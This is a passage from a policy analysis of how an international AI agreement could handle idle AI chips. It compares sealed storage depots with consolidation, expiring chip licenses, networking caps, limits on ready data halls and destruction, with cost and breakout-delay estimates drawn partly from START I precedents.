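A rule modeled on START I's limits on loading equipment would also cover network parts, which would raise costs. Optical transceivers, which connect the cables to the chips and switches, fail often in new clusters. RDP suggests keeping spares on site for 2 to 5 percent of them. An operator that had to send off site for each spare could lose the use of a link, and perhaps a whole server, while waiting for a cheap part. A separate allowance for these parts would avoid the problem but give inspectors many more small items to count.

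### What the records would reveal

Companies rarely tell their rivals how many chips they have in storage. Satya Nadella admitted that Microsoft had some but gave no number. A depot register listing each chip's model and arrival date would show when an operator was preparing to open a new data hall. Records of trays sent for repair would show each model's failure rate, which chipmakers would rather keep private. If several companies shared a depot, one company's drivers could count another's crates.

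This was less of a problem for missiles. The United States and Russia exchanged data on missiles that their governments owned, and neither government had commercial competitors at home. An inspector of AI chips might come from a country whose companies compete with the chips' owner.

An agreement could give the full register only to inspectors and let the other parties see national totals. Owners could also submit each entry as a code computed from the chip's serial number and a secret random number, and reveal the entry only when inspectors chose that crate. Owners couldn't change an entry after submitting it, because the code would no longer match, and inspectors would learn details only about the crates they opened. Inspectors would still see roughly how large the stock was when they walked through the building, so companies would have to accept that much disclosure.

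### Small operators and remote sites

Small clusters need proportionally more spares because their failures are less predictable. A cluster of 1,000 chips averages fewer than two failures a week but could have five. The table uses the same method as before, with a 9 percent failure rate, four-chip trays and a margin of three standard deviations.

| Chips in the cluster | Spare chips on site, weekly delivery | Spare chips on site, delivery every two weeks |
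|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 (2.4%) | 40 (4%) |
| 10,000 | 120 (1.2%) | 212 (2.1%) |
| 100,000 | 850 (0.85%) | 1,600 (1.6%) |

A flat allowance of 2 percent would give the smallest cluster only 20 spare chips, or five trays. Allowing every declared site at least six trays, or 24 chips, would fix this at little risk. If a country had 1,000 such sites, their total allowance would rise from 20,000 spare chips to 24,000.

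The last column of the table is realistic for data centers far from a depot or across a border from one. RDP warns that if a replacement tray has to clear customs, a four-hour repair can become a two-week outage. If a rule confined stored chips to a few depots in large countries, operators elsewhere would risk this delay with every tray beyond their allowance. They would need either a larger allowance, perhaps 4 percent, or a depot in their own region that the parties had agreed to inspect.

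New clusters also need more spares because of early failures. The cloud operator GreenNode found that 9 of its 128 H100 servers, or 7 percent, failed during the first tests, and it had to return them through the manufacturer Gigabyte and NVIDIA. It also cites another operator that reported 12 percent. A 2 percent allowance would not have covered either operator's losses. A larger allowance for the first 90 days, with a fixed end date, would cover most early failures, but an operator that often opened new halls would have the larger allowance at one site or another most of the time.

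A small operator also couldn't spread the cost of a depot over many chips. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock costs about $390,000 a year on the assumptions above, however many crates the building holds. In a shared depot with 1,389 crates, the estimated $5 million comes to roughly $3,700 per crate.

### Who would pay

Operators would pay first, but they could probably pass most of the cost on to customers while chips were scarce. The depot's $5 million a year, divided among 100,000 running chips, is about 0.6 cents per chip-hour, or 0.15 percent of a $4 rental price. Customers would be unlikely to notice the increase. Companies that run their own models would bear the cost themselves.

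The owners of withdrawn chips would lose much more from the limit itself than from storage. If a $41,700 chip loses its value evenly over five years, 100,000 withdrawn chips lose about $830 million a year, some 160 times the estimated cost of storing them. Owners would ask their governments for compensation, and the amount would matter far more to them than the terms of storage. A government that paid compensation could reasonably take over the depots as well, charging small operators by the crate and keeping each company's records separate from its competitors'.

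## Are there better ways to keep idle chips from being used?

A depot is cheap to run, but chips can be driven back from one in about three days at most. Limiting the number of ready halls could delay a breakout by months, and destroying the chips could delay it by years. Locks inside the chips could prevent the use of even those chips that inspectors never found, if engineers could make the locks secure. The most detailed proposal for an AI agreement would gather chips into fewer data centers and keep most of them running under inspection, rather than try to delay the owner.

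### Gathering chips into fewer data centers

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published this proposal in November 2025. Once the agreement took effect, each country would have 120 days to find every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, register them and move them to declared facilities. Countries would then update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer.

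Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, and owners would keep their chips. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move into larger facilities, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that only this one requires consolidation. Its list of measures includes chip registries but no rule that keeps stored chips away from data centers.

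Scher and colleagues argue that consolidating chips at a few closely watched sites limits breakout, because the threat of disabling those sites would deter violations. The chips would be ready for use just as quickly, but other countries could respond faster. A depot, by contrast, gives those countries more warning time.

Koopmanschap and Barten add that an operator could cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. This would stop a company that broke the rules, but a government planning a breakout would not switch off its own facilities. Other governments would have to sabotage or attack the data centers, which Scher and colleagues' draft allows as a last resort.

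The draft would also require space for the chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries might have to add capacity at the chosen data centers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far at around four months, about as long as the draft's whole deadline. Some chips would probably have to wait in storage, possibly beside the data halls.

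Scher and colleagues get one of their precedents for consolidation wrong. They write that Article III of START I, the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, forbade ICBMs from sharing sites with space launch facilities, but that article contains counting rules. The restrictions on space launch facilities are in Article IV, which required them to be at least 100 km from ICBM bases for silo and rail launchers and from the deployment areas of road-mobile missiles.

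But Article IV did allow ICBMs at space launch facilities, which were on its closed list of places for non-deployed missiles, with one missile allowed per launcher. Each side could have at most five such facilities and 20 launchers in total, so it could keep up to 20 missiles there. START I's cap of 50 storage and repair facilities is a better precedent for consolidation.

### Running, switched off or stored

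Renting out 100,000 chips in a monitored data center at $4 per chip-hour would bring in up to $3.5 billion a year, while storing them would cost roughly $5 million and earn nothing. If an agreement lets chips run, sending them to a depot makes little sense. The risk is that running chips are ready to use on the day their owner expels the inspectors. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s needed about seven hours to pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations.

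Running chips are also harder to check than stored ones, because inspectors have to know what the chips are computing as well as how many there are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses re-running part of an operator's declared work to see whether the results match. Inspectors would need a data center that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which the paper calls "a tall order".

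Under Scher and colleagues' draft, if inspectors can't be sure that chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. A depot is most useful for these chips because they earn no more switched off in a rack than in a crate, but the owner could restart chips left in their racks within hours.

In the earlier example, having to reinstall 100,000 H100s lengthened the run of 5 × 10^26 operations from 146 days to about 161, and storing them in a depot 1,000 km away lengthened it to 162. Storing the chips in the building next door would therefore delay the run almost as much, though the other side would be less likely to see them being moved back.

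### Licenses that expire

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) summarizes a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, that describes two kinds of control built into chips. One is offline licensing, in which a chip runs only while it has a valid license. The other limits which chips can connect to each other.

A license is a message digitally signed by an authority such as a treaty body. The chip checks the signature against a key stored in its circuits and adds the permitted computing to its allowance. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it runs out, the chip stops or slows sharply until the authority issues another license.

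*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one design in which each chip has 10,000 small security blocks that check licenses independently. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat a large number of blocks, but the blocks would be spread across the chip with no protective enclosure around them.

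How well licenses work depends on how long they last. Suppose each license allows 30 days of computing, renewal dates are spread evenly, and the authority stops renewing licenses when a breakout begins. The average chip then has 15 days left. In that time 100,000 H100s would perform about 5 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of the large run but 50 times the draft's limit. To keep the total below 10^24, licenses would have to last less than 14 hours. Stored chips need no licenses, so they would hold none, and the owner could not use them without breaking the lock.

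Licenses would also work on chips that inspectors had never found, which no depot rule can do. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips the weakest point of an agreement. They cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of them to a company, but it could trace only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. It looked only for large facilities, so a full search would find more.

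The main difficulty is that existing chips do not have secure locks. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the security features, and that the features would take another four years to become widespread. For chips that inspectors already track, Scher and colleagues think owners could retrofit them in one to two years.

A lock in firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, would be ready sooner. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that well-funded attackers might tamper with it or forge licenses. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could also refuse to install the new firmware. A government planning a breakout could do all three.

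Hardware locks are harder to defeat but also harder to repair. Baker and colleagues note that engineers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, so one mistake could require replacing millions of expensive chips.

The political objection is at least as serious, because whoever issues the licenses can shut down the other side's hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories, if they run on the same chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes remote switch-off as "akin to distributing a veto". Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches and licenses that need several countries' approval as ways to make withdrawal harder, but left both out of their requirements for a withdrawing country. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version that would let the other side see how the chips were licensed but not block them, which would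 give warning but cause no delay.

### Limits on how many chips can connect

The other control in the RAND report would stop owners from combining chips into large clusters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two versions. In one, the manufacturer fixes a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with any others. The other sets an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or the total capacity of their connections. The parties to an agreement could raise that cap later without replacing the chips.

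*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a group of 128 chips as an example. At the speeds used above, 128 H100s would need about 230 days to reach 10^24 operations and more than 300 years to reach 5 × 10^26. With GB300 chips at 8-bit precision, the times fall to about 45 days and 62 years. A 128-chip limit would block the largest runs but would not enforce a ban at 10^24 operations.

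The same groups could still run finished models, so the limit would do little against a party that already had a powerful one. If each of a group's 128 chips read or wrote 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at 32 bits each, the group would need a connection of about 4 megabits a second. If the agreement allowed 10 megabits a second, several groups could train a trillion-parameter model together, but each would need 18 days to send the 16 terabits of corrections required for every exchange. Engineers could shorten this by compressing the corrections.

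Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken the limit further. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore restricts research on such methods, but this might be hard to enforce because cloud companies also want to train models across several sites.

The limit could be built into the chips or into the equipment around them. If it is only in the cables and switches, crews could replace those when they reinstall stored chips. A limit inside the chip stays with the chip, but it has the same development problems as a license.

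### Limits on ready halls

An agreement could also limit the places where stored chips can run. The parties would declare all their data halls that are ready to run chips and keep only slightly more capacity than their permitted chips need. Owners of the remaining halls would have to remove the chillers and transformers.

This would delay a breakout much longer than a depot would. A party that built a hall as fast as anyone has so far would need about four months, including installing the chips. The large run would then finish after about 268 days, compared with 162 if the chips came from a distant depot. A party that needed a gigawatt of capacity would probably wait longer, since the fastest planned construction at that scale takes 12 months, according to Finke.

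In Gan's model of a pause, the catch-up time shrinks by about 6.3 months over two years. If the extra delay from a limit on halls, about three and a half months, counted in full toward catch-up time, it would make up more than half of that loss, while three days of trucking would make up less than 2 percent.

Satellites can help check the limit, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider them reliable for facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and warn that they might miss smaller ones. A party could therefore put 100,000 chips in 11 halls just below that size and connect them by fiber. It could also convert ordinary warehouses, as SpaceX plans to do.

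The limit would become harder to enforce over time. If the computing needed to train a given model kept falling threefold each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips now would need fewer than 10,000 in just over two years, and those could fit in small, hidden halls.

Cloud companies would probably object that they use many of the same buildings for both AI and ordinary computing. Scher and colleagues would like countries to keep AI chips apart from other computers, but concede that the two often share data centers and that separating them would be inconvenient. A limit on halls would have to count power and cooling suitable for AI racks rather than floor space, and companies would dispute what counts as suitable.

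### Destruction

Scher and colleagues decided against destroying existing chips because they wanted to preserve safe uses of AI.

That argument applies to chips that would otherwise keep running. Destroying idle chips would cost less, but at $41,700 a chip, destroying 100,000 would still cost their owners about $4.2 billion. The US government would probably have to pay compensation if it ordered the destruction.

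As with Iran's centrifuges, the delay depends on how quickly the owner could replace what it lost. Scher and colleagues' draft would let its council cap annual chip production at a level that allowed replacement of aging chips and modest growth. Suppose a country has *N* chips in service, each lasts *L* years, and the cap allows replacements but no growth. The country then receives *N*/*L* chips a year. If it diverted all of them to rebuilding a destroyed stock of *S* chips and kept its old chips running, it would need

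*L* × *S* / *N* years.

Suppose a country has 5 million chips in service, each lasting five years, and may make only enough to replace those that wear out, or 1 million a year. It could replace 100,000 destroyed chips in about five weeks. If it had destroyed 5 million, half of its original stock, replacing them would take five years. Under such a cap, destroying chips gains little when the stock is small but could prevent a rapid breakout after a deep cut.

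Unlike the other options, destruction can't be undone. Finke expects an agreement to raise its computing limit gradually as the risks fall, and owners could put stored chips back to work after each increase. Stored chips would also help if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. As in the Iran deal, governments may accept storage only because they can reverse it. But after five years in storage, the chips might be worth too little for anyone to want them back.

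### Combining the options with a depot

The table compares the options for 100,000 chips that an agreement has taken out of use. The delays are for the run of 5 × 10^26 operations and are measured relative to restarting the same chips in their racks.

| Option | Delay | Main cost | Reversible? | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot 1,000 km away | About 16 days | $5 million a year | Yes, in about a month | Count sealed crates |
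| Expiring licenses | Until the owner breaks the lock | Years of development and a loss of control | Yes, almost at once | Test the locks, which is difficult |
| Networking limit | Until the owner removes or gets around it | Chips can't train the largest models | Yes, if adjustable | Inspect chips and cables |
| Ready-hall limit | About four months | Halls without power or cooling equipment | Yes, in months | Satellites for large halls, visits for small ones |
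| Destruction | Time to buy replacements, perhaps weeks or years | $4.2 billion | No | Watch the chips being shredded |

A limit on ready halls would combine well with a depot rule, but the hall limit would provide most of the delay. Trucks could bring the chips while contractors were still building the hall, so the distance to the depot would hardly matter. The depot would help inspectors count the chips and might reveal a breakout earlier.

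Locks would benefit more directly from depots. Technicians handle data center racks every day, so an owner could disguise tampering as a repair, but nobody has a routine reason to open a sealed crate in a depot. Ansari argues that locks need to make tampering evident rather than impossible, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use, and seals would help meet it. A depot would also be a convenient place to add locks to chips made without them, because no customer would lose service.

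The parties could store idle chips and destroy the oldest ones each year, keeping newer ones as a reserve. This would cost less than destroying the whole stock at once.

Scher and colleagues' draft would need only a small change to include a depot rule. Chips doing permitted work could stay in monitored data centers. If inspectors ordered an owner to switch chips off for more than a short period, the owner would have to move them to a declared depot. The drawback is that inspectors would have a few more sites to inspect, so each country would need to keep its depots few and large.
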